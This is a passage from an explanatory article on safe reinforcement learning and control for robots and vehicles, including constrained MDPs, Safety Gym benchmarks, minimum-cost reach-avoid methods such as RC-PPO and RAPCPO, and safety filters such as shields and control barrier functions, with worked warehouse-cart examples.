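Many proofs also assume perfect sensors. The competition's robot controller, for example, receives the robot's exact position, direction and speed. Suppose the cart approaching the line measures its distance with an error of up to 0.2 m. Its speed can then be wrong by up to 0.1 m/s, which adds up to 0.1 m of error every second. After three seconds, the cart is between 0.325 and 0.925 m from the line, so it still meets its requirement. But if the sensor overestimates the distance by 0.2 m every time, a cart that started 4 m away crosses the line during the fifth second, so this time the violation is real and not a product of loose enclosures.

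Limits on disturbances need the same scrutiny. In the cruise-control task, which all four tools proved within about three seconds, the car in front brakes at roughly 2 m/s². The proof doesn't cover emergency braking, which can be several times harder in real cars. For the patrol robot, adding a disturbance of up to 0.5 units per step lowered AMYTISS's probability from 0.81 to 0.64.

A proof's guarantee also depends on the specification. The competition models the robot as a single point, so a real robot could hit the obstacle while its centre stayed clear, unless the engineers enlarged the obstacle in the model. Like any plain reach-avoid requirement, the competition's also allows the robot to leave the goal once the task ends.

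## How much goal reaching is lost when safety constraints are trained in?

Testing and proof apply to a controller that already exists. Engineers can also build the safety requirement into training, usually with reinforcement learning, in which a controller tries actions in a simulator and receives a reward after each one. The learning algorithm then adjusts the controller to increase the return, which is the total reward over a whole run.

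### Why a fixed penalty is hard to set

One way to teach safety is to subtract a penalty from the reward for every unsafe step. Suppose the cart has a direct route that earns 20 but spends 30 steps in the restricted zone, and a longer route that earns 15 and avoids the zone. With a penalty of w per unsafe step, the direct route earns 20 − 30w. If w is 0.1, the direct route still earns 17, which is more than 15, so the cart learns to take it through the zone.

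A large penalty may instead teach the cart to stay parked. Suppose its first attempts, before it has learned either route, earn about 2 for progress and spend 5 steps in the zone. If w is 1, each attempt scores −3 and standing still scores 0, so the cart may learn not to move before it finds the way around. Any penalty between about 0.17 and 0.4 would avoid both problems, but the designer would need to know both routes and the cart's early mistakes in advance to calculate that range.

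Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning*, also argue that a designer cannot calculate the right penalty from a safety requirement before training starts. They add that even a penalty that eventually produces a safe controller does nothing to keep the vehicle safe while it learns. Safety during training matters much more for a robot on a real floor than for one in a simulator.

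### A penalty that adjusts itself

A constrained MDP keeps the reward and the cost separate, and the algorithm looks for the controller π that solves:

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

J_r is the expected return, J_c is the expected total cost and d is the designer's limit. The Lagrangian method rewrites this as a problem with an adjustable penalty λ:

max over π of min over λ ≥ 0 of [ J_r(π) − λ · (J_c(π) − d) ]

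If a controller exceeds the limit, raising λ lowers the value in brackets without bound, so that controller can't be the best. If a controller is within the limit, the value is lowest at λ = 0, where it equals the controller's return. The two problems therefore have the same solution.

In practice, the algorithm improves the controller a little under the current penalty, measures the average cost over a batch of runs, and then updates the penalty:

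new λ = max(0, λ + η · (average cost − d))

The step size η controls how fast the penalty weight λ changes. Suppose the cart is allowed to spend an average of 25 steps in the zone, η is 0.01, and λ starts at 0.10.

| Update | Average unsafe steps | New penalty λ | Value of the direct route | Value of the longer route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0.15 | 15.5 | 15 |
| 2 | 30 | 0.20 | 14.0 | 15 |
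| 3 | 18 | 0.13 | 16.1 | 15 |

After the first update, the direct route is still worth more, so the cart keeps using it and the penalty rises again. After the second update, the longer route is worth more, so the cart starts to use it. The average falls to 18, and the third update lowers the penalty.

The penalty will keep moving above and below 1/6, the value at which the two routes score the same. The best controller within the limit takes the direct route in five runs out of six, averaging exactly 25 unsafe steps and a return of about 19.2. No fixed penalty makes this mixture score higher than every alternative, because the direct route scores higher when the penalty is below 1/6, the other route scores higher when it is above, and every mixture scores the same at 1/6.

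In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) compared a fixed penalty with a Lagrangian one on a task in which a simple robot drives to a series of goals among hazards, with a cost limit of 25. A fixed penalty of 1 per unit of cost was too strict on the easiest of three levels, where the average cost was 10, and too lenient on the middle and hardest levels, where it was 50 and 88. The Lagrangian penalty kept the average cost under 25 on all three. On the easiest level it also gave a higher return than the fixed penalty, 34.3 compared with 27.1, because the robot used almost all of its allowed cost.

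### What Safety Gym measured in 2019

Much of the research on this trade-off goes back to Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks that Ray and colleagues built at OpenAI. It has three robots. Point moves on a flat plane and has one control for turning and one for driving. Car has two separately driven wheels, which it must coordinate even to go straight. Doggo has four legs with three controls each, and must learn to walk as well as navigate.

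The robot has to drive to a goal, press a button or push a box to a goal. After each success, the simulator picks a new target, so a good controller succeeds many times in a run of 1,000 steps. The hazards are circles on the floor. The robot can enter them, but each step inside one adds 1 to the run's safety cost. Some tasks also add to this cost when the robot touches pillars, fragile vases, moving objects or the wrong button. The simulator rearranges the layout before every run, so the robot cannot memorise a route.

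Ray and colleagues trained five algorithms on each of 18 combinations of three robots, three tasks and two hazard densities, with a limit of 25 on the average cost per run. PPO and TRPO are standard algorithms that do not use the cost. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian add the adjustable penalty. CPO (constrained policy optimization) calculates a new penalty from scratch at every update. The table gives averages over the 18 combinations as percentages of PPO's results.

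| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost per step over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| TRPO | 109 | 113 | 100 |
| CPO | 78 | 59 | 65 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 33 | 1.8 | 27 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 24 | 2.6 | 25 |

"Violation" counts only the unsafe steps above the limit, as a percentage of PPO's excess. For example, if the limit is 25 and PPO averages 125 unsafe steps on a task, PPO is 100 over. A violation of 2.6% then means about 28 unsafe steps, and 59% means 84. The Lagrangian controllers came close to the limit, while CPO kept most of the return but stayed far over the limit. Ray and colleagues rank every controller that breaks the limit below every controller that meets it, so by their rule CPO's 78% return doesn't make up for its violations.

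The Lagrangian controllers lost two thirds to three quarters of PPO's return, but the loss varied greatly between tasks. This table shows the percentage of PPO's return they kept.

| Tasks | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|
| Point | 35 | 57 |
| Car | 37 | 37 |
| Doggo | 0 | 5 |
| Fewer hazards (all robots) | 35 | 51 |
| More hazards (all robots) | 13 | 15 |

Doggo's results lower the averages. Without a cost limit, it learned to walk and earned high returns, so it can do the tasks. With the limit, it learned to do almost nothing useful, much like the parked cart. For the two simpler robots, the loss was closer to a half or two thirds.

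The return combines a bonus for reaching each goal with smaller rewards for moving towards it, so these percentages are not shares of trips completed. The results for any single task are also rough, since Ray and colleagues trained each controller only three times. In Tomilin and colleagues' tests on their own tasks, three training runs gave a margin of error of about 40% either way.

### Has the trade-off narrowed?

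Safety-Gymnasium, a 2023 successor to Safety Gym, has Point and Car versions of the same tasks. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) trained controllers on some of these tasks and recorded people driving the robots with a keyboard. In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) trained a controller called AS-SAC with a cost limit of 25. AS-SAC builds on SAC, an algorithm that does not use the cost.

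| Task | Controller | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, drive to goals | SAC, no limit | 27.5 | 49 |
| Point, drive to goals | AS-SAC, limit 25 | 18.1 | 23 |
| Point, drive to goals | Person | 11.4 | 0 |
| Car, press buttons | SAC, no limit | 19.5 | 299 |
| Car, press buttons | Person | 14.1 | 0 |
| Car, push a box | SAC, no limit | 1.5 | 245 |
| Car, push a box | Person | 7.5 | 0 |

AS-SAC makes later rewards count for less after every unsafe step, as if the run might end there, instead of subtracting a penalty. For example, if each unsafe step multiplies later rewards by 0.9, three unsafe steps leave those rewards at 73% of their value. On the point goal task, AS-SAC kept about two thirds of SAC's return, though this comparison is rough because the two results come from separate experiments. It also took three million training steps to get under the cost limit of 25 (after one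 million it was still over), and the cost varied enough between training runs that some probably ended above the limit. On the car's button task, Milosevic and colleagues found that a version of AS-SAC either exceeded the limit or lost its return.

Tomilin and colleagues give a fuller comparison for a point robot, trained for 500 million steps, compared with 10 million for Point in Safety Gym. Their tasks are harder, so the returns themselves are not comparable with those from Safety-Gymnasium. Each entry gives the return, then the cost. FOCOPS is a newer algorithm that restricts how far each update can change the controller.

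| Level of the goal task | PPO, no limit | PPO-Lagrangian | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 36.6, cost 100 | 34.3, cost 25 | 37.2, cost 25 |
| Middle | 30.0, cost 97 | 16.7, cost 7 | 73.3, cost 25 |
| Hardest | 25.7, cost 193 | 7.0, cost 19 | 63.6, cost 27 |

On the easiest level, PPO-Lagrangian kept 94% of PPO's return while cutting the constraint cost by three quarters. On the hardest level, it kept only 27% of PPO's return. In one run on the easiest level, another constrained controller reached 31 goals, compared with 33 for PPO.

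On the two harder levels, FOCOPS earned more than twice the return of PPO, which had no limit to obey. A limit cannot raise the best possible return, because a controller without one is free to drive in exactly the same way, so PPO must have learned a poor controller. The measure used for Safety Gym, percentage of PPO's return, can therefore understate or overstate the loss.

For simple robots that drive to goals, the trade-off between safety and goal reaching has narrowed a lot, at least with long training and a well-chosen algorithm. The evidence for car-like robots is weaker. In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) report that their algorithm, COX-Q, settled below a stricter cost limit of 10 on five Safety-Gymnasium tasks, two of them with the Car robot. Its returns were similar to or higher than those of other cost-limiting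 algorithms. But Li and colleagues didn't train a controller without a limit on these tasks, so the results don't show how much the limit reduced returns.

When Tomilin and colleagues replaced the robots' distance readings with small camera images, every algorithm they tried earned less reward and had more trouble meeting the safety limit. On five of the eight tasks, no algorithm learned anything useful from images, even without a limit.

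### Is the loss inherent?

Some goal reaching has to be lost if the fastest way to the goal goes through a hazard, because a vehicle that avoids the hazard will take longer. Each equal tightening of a safety limit should also lose at least as much return as the one before. Suppose an engineer has the best controllers for safety cost limits of 15 and 35 and tosses a coin before each run to choose between them. The average cost is at most 25 and the average return is halfway between theirs, so the best controller for a limit of 25 must do at least that well. Tightening the limit from 25 to 15 therefore loses at least as much return as tightening it from 35 to 25. Tomilin and colleagues saw this pattern when they trained PPO-Lagrangian with these three limits.

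But a lot of the measured loss comes from the algorithms and their settings. In a task where the point robot pushes a block to a goal, Tomilin and colleagues changed one PPO-Lagrangian setting unrelated to safety, which controls how much the controller can change in one update. The return rose from 25 to 81 while the cost stayed at about 25. Anyone who had tested only the original value might have blamed the safety limit for the low return.

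The human drivers earned five times SAC's return on the box-pushing task without violating any safety constraints, so a safe controller could in principle do far better than SAC did. On the point goal task, they earned less than half of SAC's return. That is consistent with a real trade-off between safety and goal reaching, but it doesn't show how large the trade-off has to be, because some of the gap may come from imperfect driving with a keyboard.

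Li and colleagues measured arrivals more directly in SMARTS, a traffic simulator. In one scenario, a car on a two-lane highway had to overtake and reach its goal within 60 seconds. They ran each trained controller 2,000 times. Two of the controllers had almost the same number of collisions (97 and 99), but one ran out of time in 887 runs and the other in none. A few runs ended off the road. If all the rest reached the goal, the arrival rates were about 51% and 95%.

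The two controllers differed mainly in how they explored during training. The better one came from COX-Q, which, when reward and cost pull in opposite directions, looks for a change that makes neither worse. Li and colleagues trained each controller only once, so luck could explain part of the gap. Even so, it is hard to blame 887 timeouts on safety when another controller was about as safe and had none. (Neither was very safe. The intended limit allowed roughly one collision in 1,000 runs, and both had about one in 20. Other cars in this simulator change lanes instantly and without signalling, which makes some collisions very hard to avoid.)

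Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) found in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* that many of these algorithms underestimate future cost. Suppose two routes each cost 20, and the controller's estimates for them are independent and equally likely to be 15 or 25. If it picks the route with the lower estimate, that estimate will be 15 three times out of four and 25 otherwise, or 17.5 on average. Each estimate is correct on average, but choosing the lower one biases the result downward, so the controller drives into places that are more dangerous than it estimated.

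To correct this, they store recent unsafe states and add an extra cost to states that resemble them, then reduce the extra cost if the cost estimates become too high. On goal tasks with the Point and Car robots, this led to fewer violations during training, with returns similar to or better than those of other methods. Li and colleagues also found that underestimated cost was the main obstacle in their navigation tasks, where unsafe steps are rare and the controller has few to learn from.

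### One controller for many requirements

Each of these controllers learned one task under one limit. If the warehouse changes its rules, the engineers may have to train the cart again. Jackermeier and Abate (2025), in *DeepLTL*, train a single controller that can follow many requirements written in linear temporal logic, including ones it was not trained on.

The software first turns the formula into an automaton, a diagram of stages that tracks how much of the task is done. It then looks for paths through the diagram that satisfy the formula and writes each one as a list of steps of the form "reach this while avoiding that". For example, "visit the charger, then the loading point, and never enter the zone" becomes two steps: reach the charger while avoiding the zone, then reach the loading point while avoiding the zone. The neural network is trained on many such lists, so a new formula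 gives it another problem of the same kind.

In experiments that included a simulated robot driving among coloured zones, the controller satisfied new formulas more often and more efficiently than earlier methods did. A single step in a forbidden zone breaks the formula, so this safety requirement is stricter than an average limit of 25. Training doesn't guarantee the controller will always meet it.

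### Do constraints only move the problem?

Ray and colleagues discuss a more basic criticism of constrained training. People who write bad reward functions may also write bad cost functions, and the vehicle will then stay within a limit on the wrong thing. In the easier version of Safety Gym's goal task, for example, hitting the vase doesn't count as a violation, so a robot can hit it in every run and still have no recorded safety violations.

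They reply that constraints work alongside other ways of specifying what people want. Algorithms that learn a reward function from human examples or judgements can also learn a cost function. They also suggest that constraints may be easier to learn and to reuse. For example, a cost for hitting people applies whichever product is being assembled, whereas a reward for assembling one product gives little information about how to assemble another.

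A safety constraint is easier to judge when it is kept separate from the reward. Someone who knows the warehouse can judge whether 25 steps in the restricted zone is too many, but would struggle to judge a penalty of 0.17 per step. This helps only with constraints that someone has thought to include.

Papadopoulos and Vouros's results suggest that learning unstated costs from human demonstrations is still difficult. They gave each algorithm 40 human drives per task, none with an unsafe step, and did not tell it what the costs were. On the point goal task, two established methods had costs of about 63, no better than PPO with no safety training. Their own method, SafeQIL, reduced the cost to 34, but its return of 5.3 was less than half of what the people earned. On the car's button task, SafeQIL had a cost of 70 and a return below zero, while the people earned 14.1 with zero cost. The demonstrations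 and tests used the same task, so the experiments don't show whether a learned constraint would carry over to a new one.

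## Can a vehicle use the least energy and still arrive safely?

The cart crossed the warehouse on 23 of its 25 units of energy. That is within budget, but another run might have needed only 15, and a constrained MDP gives the cart no reason to look for it, because energy only has to stay under the limit. The minimum-cost reach-avoid problem makes arrival and safety the requirements and asks for the controller that meets them with the least energy. So, Ge and Fan (2024), in *Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning*, write it as:

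minimise c(s₀, a₀) + c(s₁, a₁) + … , up to the move that reaches the goal
subject to: the run ends in the goal set and never enters the unsafe set

The vehicle is allowed to arrive late, so travel time matters only through its effect on energy use. If a motor's power use grows with the square of its effort, running it at half the effort for twice as long uses half the energy, so a slow run saves energy. A drone uses energy just to stay in the air, so a slow run can use a lot of energy.

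With an exact model of how the vehicle moves, software can compute one low-energy path by numerical optimisation, but it must repeat the computation for every new starting point. A controller trained by So and colleagues covers all starting points.

### Why weights and limits can miss the best controller

Two simple approaches, subtracting energy from the reward and limiting the average energy, both fail in a small example by So and colleagues. Adapted to a warehouse, the example has a cart that starts from bay A or bay B with equal probability and has two choices in each.

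| Start | Choice | Energy | Reward | Arrives? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Near loading point | 10 | 10 | Yes |
| A | Far loading point | 20 | 20 | Yes |
| B | Only loading point | 30 | 20 | Yes |
| B | Stay parked | 0 | 0 | No |

The best controller drives to the near point from A and to the loading point from B. It always arrives, and it uses 20 units of energy on average.

Suppose the designer scores each choice as reward minus w times energy. The near point scores highest from A only if w is at least 1, but driving scores higher than parking from B only if w is at most 2/3, so no single weight produces the best controller.

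Now suppose the designer limits average energy to 20, which is exactly what the best controller uses. That controller earns an average reward of 15. A different one always picks the far point from A and sets off from B in only two runs out of three. It also averages 20 units, but it earns about 16.7, so the constrained MDP prefers it even though one run in six never arrives. (The paper prints 23.33 because it drops a factor of one half, but the conclusion is the same.)

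The example depends on giving the far loading point twice the reward of the near one. If every arrival earned 50, a weight of 1 would produce the best controller. The example therefore proves only that a weighted sum can fail. However, most learning algorithms discount later rewards, so arrivals at different times score differently even when the designer values them equally.

A limit on average energy is harder to make work. Even with equal rewards, a limit of 15 leaves the cart parked in some runs from B, and a limit of 25 does not push the cart toward the near point from A. Separate limits of 10 for A and 30 for B would work, but a designer would have to solve the problem first to know those numbers. The method of So and colleagues finds a limit for each starting state automatically.

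### One number for arrival and safety

The method builds on the reach-avoid value function, which condenses arrival and safety into one number. Let g be zero or less exactly when the vehicle is in the goal set, and let h be above zero exactly when it is in the unsafe set. For the cart, g is the distance to the goal minus 0.3, and h is 0.5 minus the distance to the obstacle. The value of a run is:

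V(s₀) = min over T of max{ g(s_T), h(s₀), …, h(s_T) }

With T as the arrival time, this is the negative of the robustness of the cart's "until" formula. A value of zero or less means the vehicle arrives safely.

The value at one instant also follows from the value at the next:

V(sₜ) = max{ h(sₜ), min{ g(sₜ), V(sₜ₊₁) } }

The inner minimum takes the better of arriving now and arriving later, and the outer maximum ensures that the present danger still counts. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021) brought this recursion into reinforcement learning. On the cart's record, the calculation starts at the last instant and works backwards.

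| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g (m) | 4.7 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| h (m) | −1.5 | −0.7 | −0.2 | −0.4 | −1.1 | −1.9 |
| V (m) | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| V if the cart passes the obstacle at 0.4 m (m) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

At 2 seconds, for example, V is max{−0.2, min{2.7, −0.1}}, which is −0.1. In the last row, the cart comes too close at 2 seconds, so V is positive up to then. From 3 seconds onwards, V is negative because a cart that started there would arrive safely.

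Energy doesn't fit into this function, because the function depends on extreme moments while energy adds up over the whole run. Pushing V further below zero gives the cart more clearance or a more central arrival, but it doesn't save energy. Any controller with V at or below zero already solves the reach-avoid problem, as So and colleagues point out, which leaves room to choose the controller that uses the least energy.

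### How RC-PPO finds the smallest budget

So and colleagues call their algorithm RC-PPO, for "reach constrained proximal policy optimization". It adapts PPO, the standard learning algorithm from the Safety Gym comparison, in four steps:

1. Add two entries to the state. A flag y is −1 until the vehicle enters an unsafe state and 1 from then on. A counter z holds the remaining energy budget, like the counter in the cart's energy rule.
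2. Redefine the goal with one score, max{ g(s), C·y, −z }, where C is any positive constant. This score is zero or less only if the vehicle is in the goal set, has never been unsafe and has not overspent. The task is now simply to reach a set of states.
3. Train one controller for all budgets. Each training run starts with a random budget, and the controller takes the remaining budget as an input.
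4. Search for the smallest budget with which the vehicle still arrives. At this stage, the controller takes its most likely action in each state instead of a random one, and the software adjusts the learned value to match.

With a budget of 25 units, the cart's recorded run ends with 2 units left. The distance to the goal sets its final score, −0.1, so the run succeeds. With a budget of 22, the same run ends 1 unit over budget, the score is 1, and the run fails.

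The search in step 4 uses bisection, which repeatedly halves the range. Suppose the cart needs at least 17 units of energy to arrive safely from its current state, and the search starts with a range from 0 to 40. The software checks the learned value at 20 units, which is enough. It then finds that 10 and 15 are too little and 17.5 is enough. A few more checks bring it as close to 17 as needed. Each check only evaluates a neural network, so the cart doesn't have to move. The search relies on the fact that a bigger energy budget never makes safe arrival harder, but the learned value can break this rule where the network is inaccurate.

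The controller's behavior depends on its budget. In a task where a motor must swing a pendulum upright, the trained controller saved energy when the budget was too small, but never got the pendulum upright. When the budget was large, it swung the pendulum up quickly but wasted energy.

### What the tests found

So and colleagues used six simulated tasks: the pendulum, the Point robot from Safety Gym, a one-legged hopper, a two-legged runner, an F-16, and a quadrotor flying through a city in the wind. They measured how often each controller reached the goal without a safety violation, and the total cost of the run. The cost mostly measures control effort rather than simulated battery use.

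When the other algorithms were rewarded only for arriving, they very rarely arrived, and RC-PPO had the highest arrival rate on every task. When the others were retrained with extra rewards for progress, the best of them arrived about as often as RC-PPO, but RC-PPO's cost was up to 57% lower.

The savings came from different behaviour. The pendulum's motor is too weak to lift it directly, and RC-PPO learned to build up the swing gradually, which took longer but used less energy. This task has no unsafe states, so it doesn't test safety. The quadrotor's energy use includes the energy it needs to stay up. With RC-PPO, it first flew downwind instead of against the wind, arrived sooner and used less energy.

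The comparison with algorithms that limit energy use was not entirely fair. Their limits were a tenth, a third or all of RC-PPO's own average energy use. If RC-PPO used close to the least energy possible, arriving within the two lower limits may have been impossible.

Their test of fixed weights was more thorough. They trained PPO with 75 combinations of a reward for arriving, a penalty for each step outside the goal and a weight on energy. RC-PPO beat the best trade-offs between arrival and energy use from these combinations. But every combination set the step penalty to at least 1, so they all favoured fast arrival to some degree, which the original problem does not. The search is good evidence that tuning weights is a poor way to find a low-energy controller, but it doesn't show whether a better-designed reward could match RC-PPO.

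RC-PPO's theory assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result. This rules out randomly varying the simulator during training, a common way to prepare controllers for real machines. After training, however, So and colleagues added noise to the pendulum controllers' commands. The table gives what they call the "additional cost" for three controllers that always reached the goal.

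| Controller | No noise | Small noise | Large noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| RC-PPO | 35 | 41 | 133 |
| RESPO, which limits cost | 92 | 94 | 179 |
| PPO with a low energy weight | 98 | 99 | 150 |

RC-PPO stayed the cheapest, but its cost almost quadrupled and most of its lead disappeared.

Another weakness is that when the vehicle can't reach the goal, a crash may not worsen its value. Suppose one cart stops 3 m from the goal, and another gets equally close and then hits the obstacle. Both have a value of 2.7, because the value is the best score from the whole run, and the second cart got that score before it crashed. The algorithm therefore doesn't favor the cart that failed safely.

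### When arrival depends on chance

If every route carries some risk of collision, no energy budget can guarantee safe arrival. In *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore require the probability of safe arrival to be at least p and minimise the expected cost. Their motivating example is a warehouse vehicle that has to reach a loading dock without hitting workers, while using as little battery power as possible.

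They change the recursion to:

V(s) = max{ h(s), min{ g(s), γ · E[V(s′)] } }

E[V(s′)] is the average value of the next state. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so the recursion has exactly one solution. In the simplest scaling, g is −1 in the goal set and positive elsewhere, while h is 1 in the unsafe set and −1 elsewhere. Pan and colleagues prove that if V(s) is negative, the probability of safe arrival from s is at least −V(s). They call any function that gives this lower bound a reach-avoid probability certificate.

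Take the cart at the junction again, with its chances in the short aisle of 0.90 for arriving, 0.02 for colliding and 0.08 for backing out. The goal has a value of −1 and a collision has a value of 1, so with γ = 0.99:

V = 0.99 × (−0.90 + 0.02 + 0.08 · V), which gives V ≈ −0.946

The certificate guarantees at least a 94.6% chance of safe arrival, and the true chance is 97.8%. Most of the gap exists because a collision counts as 1 instead of 0, so the chance of colliding is subtracted from the chance of arriving, and the rest comes from discounting.

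Discounting weakens the guarantee far more on longer trips. If a vehicle is certain to arrive safely after exactly T steps, its value is −γᵀ, so the certificate guarantees a probability of safe arrival of only γᵀ.

| Steps to the goal | 10 | 50 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified chance with γ = 0.99 | 90% | 61% | 13% | 0.004% |
| Certified chance with γ = 0.999 | 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |

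With γ = 0.99, a designer who requires a 90% chance of arriving safely could not certify any trip longer than ten steps. A controller trained to meet that requirement would have to reach the goal quickly, which defeats the purpose of leaving the arrival time free. Raising γ closer to 1 allows longer trips but can make learning harder. Pan and colleagues used 0.999 for their own algorithm and 0.99 for the others, which did much worse at 0.999.

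### Correcting for the discount

Their algorithm, RAPCPO, divides the certified probability by a correction factor φ, the average of γᵀ over the runs that arrive safely. For the trip that always takes 200 steps, the certified probability and φ are both 0.134, so the division gives the correct answer of 100%.

Pan and colleagues say that the corrected number is "not a certified probability bound". With exact values, it would still be a lower bound on the true probability of arriving safely. A run that arrives safely after T steps adds at most γᵀ to the certified probability, and a failed run adds nothing or reduces it. The certified probability is therefore at most φ times the true one, so dividing it by φ can't give a number above the true probability. But the software has to estimate φ from the successful runs it has seen, and an estimate that is too low can make the corrected number too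 high. Suppose the true probability is 60%, failed runs add nothing and φ is 0.134, so the certified probability is about 8%. If the software estimates φ as 0.10, the corrected number is 80%. The uncorrected number is also an estimate in practice, because a neural network learns V.

During training, RAPCPO tries to improve the chance of arrival from every state, but it also tries to reduce cost in states where the corrected number is at least p.

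With equal amounts of training, RAPCPO reached the goal safely in 78% of runs with the Point robot, compared with 62% for RC-PPO, and in 89% with the F-16, compared with 74%. On the hopper and the two-legged runner, with 10% random noise in their actions, it had lower costs and higher arrival rates than every other algorithm tested, even when RC-PPO got twice as much training. The correction also lowered costs while keeping arrival rates high enough. (In So and colleagues' version of the Point task, whose set-up Pan and colleagues follow, the robot can start inside a hazard, so some of the failures may have been unavoidable.)

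All the main results use p = 0.5, so they don't test whether the algorithm could meet a requirement such as 99%. On the hopper, p worked more like a tuning parameter than a requirement. With p at 0, the hopper hardly moved, like the parked cart. Any setting from 0.1 to 0.7 gave high arrival rates with moderate energy use. From 0.8 upwards, energy use rose sharply and the arrival rate barely improved.

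A task with a deadline can be solved without discounting. *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* adds the remaining time to the state and gives a reward of 1 for a safe arrival. The best expected reward then equals the highest possible probability of arriving safely by the deadline, rather than a lower bound on it, although the network only approximates this value. The paper tests the method on a simulated car in a controlled drift. The method maximises the probability of safe arrival and does not try to save energy.

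### Staying safe after arrival

All of these versions of the problem, like plain reach-avoid, end when the vehicle arrives, so a cart that saves energy by not braking could hit a shelf just after reaching the goal. *Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations* (Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) defines a stricter task, reach-always-avoid, in which the vehicle must reach the goal at some time and never enter an unsafe state, before or after arriving.

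Software can provably solve this task in two stages. The first stage computes, for every state, the best safety margin that the vehicle can keep forever, regardless of the goal. The second stage solves an ordinary reach-avoid problem in which a goal state counts only if its margin is positive.

Suppose the cart is 0.1 m inside the goal area, 0.4 m from a line it must not cross, and can slow by 1 m/s every second. At 1 m/s it needs 0.5 m to stop, so its best margin is −0.1 m and the state doesn't count as an arrival. At 0.5 m/s it needs 0.125 m, so its best margin is 0.275 m and the state counts.

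From some states the cart can reach the goal or stay safe but not both, so checking each separately would not be enough. For example, it might either coast into the goal area too fast or brake now and stop short. The controller may also need to remember whether the cart has already arrived, because the right action from the same spot can differ before and after arrival. Sharpless and colleagues add the best goal score and the worst safety score so far to the state, and prove that no further memory would help.

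In a small grid world where the vehicle constantly drifts forwards, the ordinary reach-avoid controller avoided the obstacle on its way to the goal but could end up where a later collision was unavoidable. The new controller reached the goal and stayed safe. An expanded version of the paper, Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), has harder tests, including one in which an F-16 must fly through a gate and then turn in time to avoid a wall. Over 1,000 runs per task, the new algorithm had the highest or second-highest success rate on every task. Most of the ten other algorithms, including RC-PPO, often either reached the goal or stayed safe, but few did both.

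The proofs again assume that actions have predictable results. When the researchers added random noise to the two-legged runner's motion, their algorithm beat the next best by 8 to 22 percentage points at every noise level except the highest, where all the algorithms did equally badly. Those figures come from the best of three training runs for each algorithm, so a typical run would probably do worse. The method also ignores energy, so a controller that brakes gently and one that wastes half its battery score the same if their margins are equal.

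## What does a safety filter do while the vehicle drives?

A trained goal controller can do well in every test and still propose an action that leads to a crash. A safety filter sits between the controller and the motors, and at each step it passes on, alters or replaces the action the controller proposes. The filter has to intervene while a safe action still exists. The controller can be a neural network far too large to verify, because the safety argument concerns only the filter.

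### Listing the permitted actions

A shield is a filter that works from a finite model, such as a Markov decision process. Before the vehicle sets off, software computes the risk of each action in each state, which is the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state if the vehicle takes that action and then drives as safely as possible. While the vehicle drives, the shield permits only actions whose risk is below a threshold. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that automates this for small grid worlds that contain lava. The tool writes the model, computes the risks and marks each action as allowed or not for the learning algorithm. With thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, the shield in effect kept the agent a minimum distance from the lava.

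Suppose the cart is at a junction where the short aisle has a risk of 2%, the long aisle 0.5% and waiting 0%. A threshold of 1% blocks only the short aisle. A threshold of 0.1% blocks both aisles, so the cart stays parked. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) compares each action's risk with that of the safest available action, instead of with a fixed threshold. Its strictness setting ranges from 0, which blocks nothing, to 1, which permits only the safest actions.

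A threshold for single actions does not limit the risk of the whole run. If the cart takes 100 actions that each carry an independent 1% chance of a collision, the chance of at least one collision is about 63%.

The original paper, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), proves that its shields prevent violations and block an action only if a violation could follow. The proof applies to the real vehicle only if the finite model covers everything the vehicle can do.

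### Finding the nearest safe action

Speeds and steering angles vary continuously, so a filter can also adjust an action slightly instead of blocking it. A control barrier function h is positive in safe states and zero at their edge (the opposite sign from the barrier certificate B). For a controller that acts in steps, the condition is:

h(next state) ≥ (1 − α) · h(current state), with α above 0 and at most 1

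The margin h may shrink by at most a fraction α per step, and it never falls below zero. The filter picks the action that meets this condition and is closest to the proposed one.

Suppose the cart is 1.2 m from the obstacle and sets its speed once a second. With the usual 0.5 m limit, h is 0.7. If α is 0.5, h must still be at least 0.35 a second later. The goal controller outputs a speed of 0.8 m/s straight toward the obstacle, which would bring h down to −0.1, so the filter reduces the speed to 0.35 m/s. Over the next second, the filter allows at most 0.175 m/s, so the cart slows down smoothly as it approaches.

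In two dimensions, the filter changes only the part of the motion that matters. Let u be the proposed velocity and a an arrow of length 1 pointing at the obstacle. The filtered velocity is approximately:

u − a · max(0, a·u − α·h)

Here a·u is the speed towards the obstacle. If the proposed velocity is 0.8 m/s forwards and 0.2 m/s sideways, the filter reduces the forward speed to 0.35 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged.

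A smaller α makes the cart more cautious. At the same distance, it may approach at 0.7 m/s if α is 1, but only 0.07 m/s if α is 0.1.

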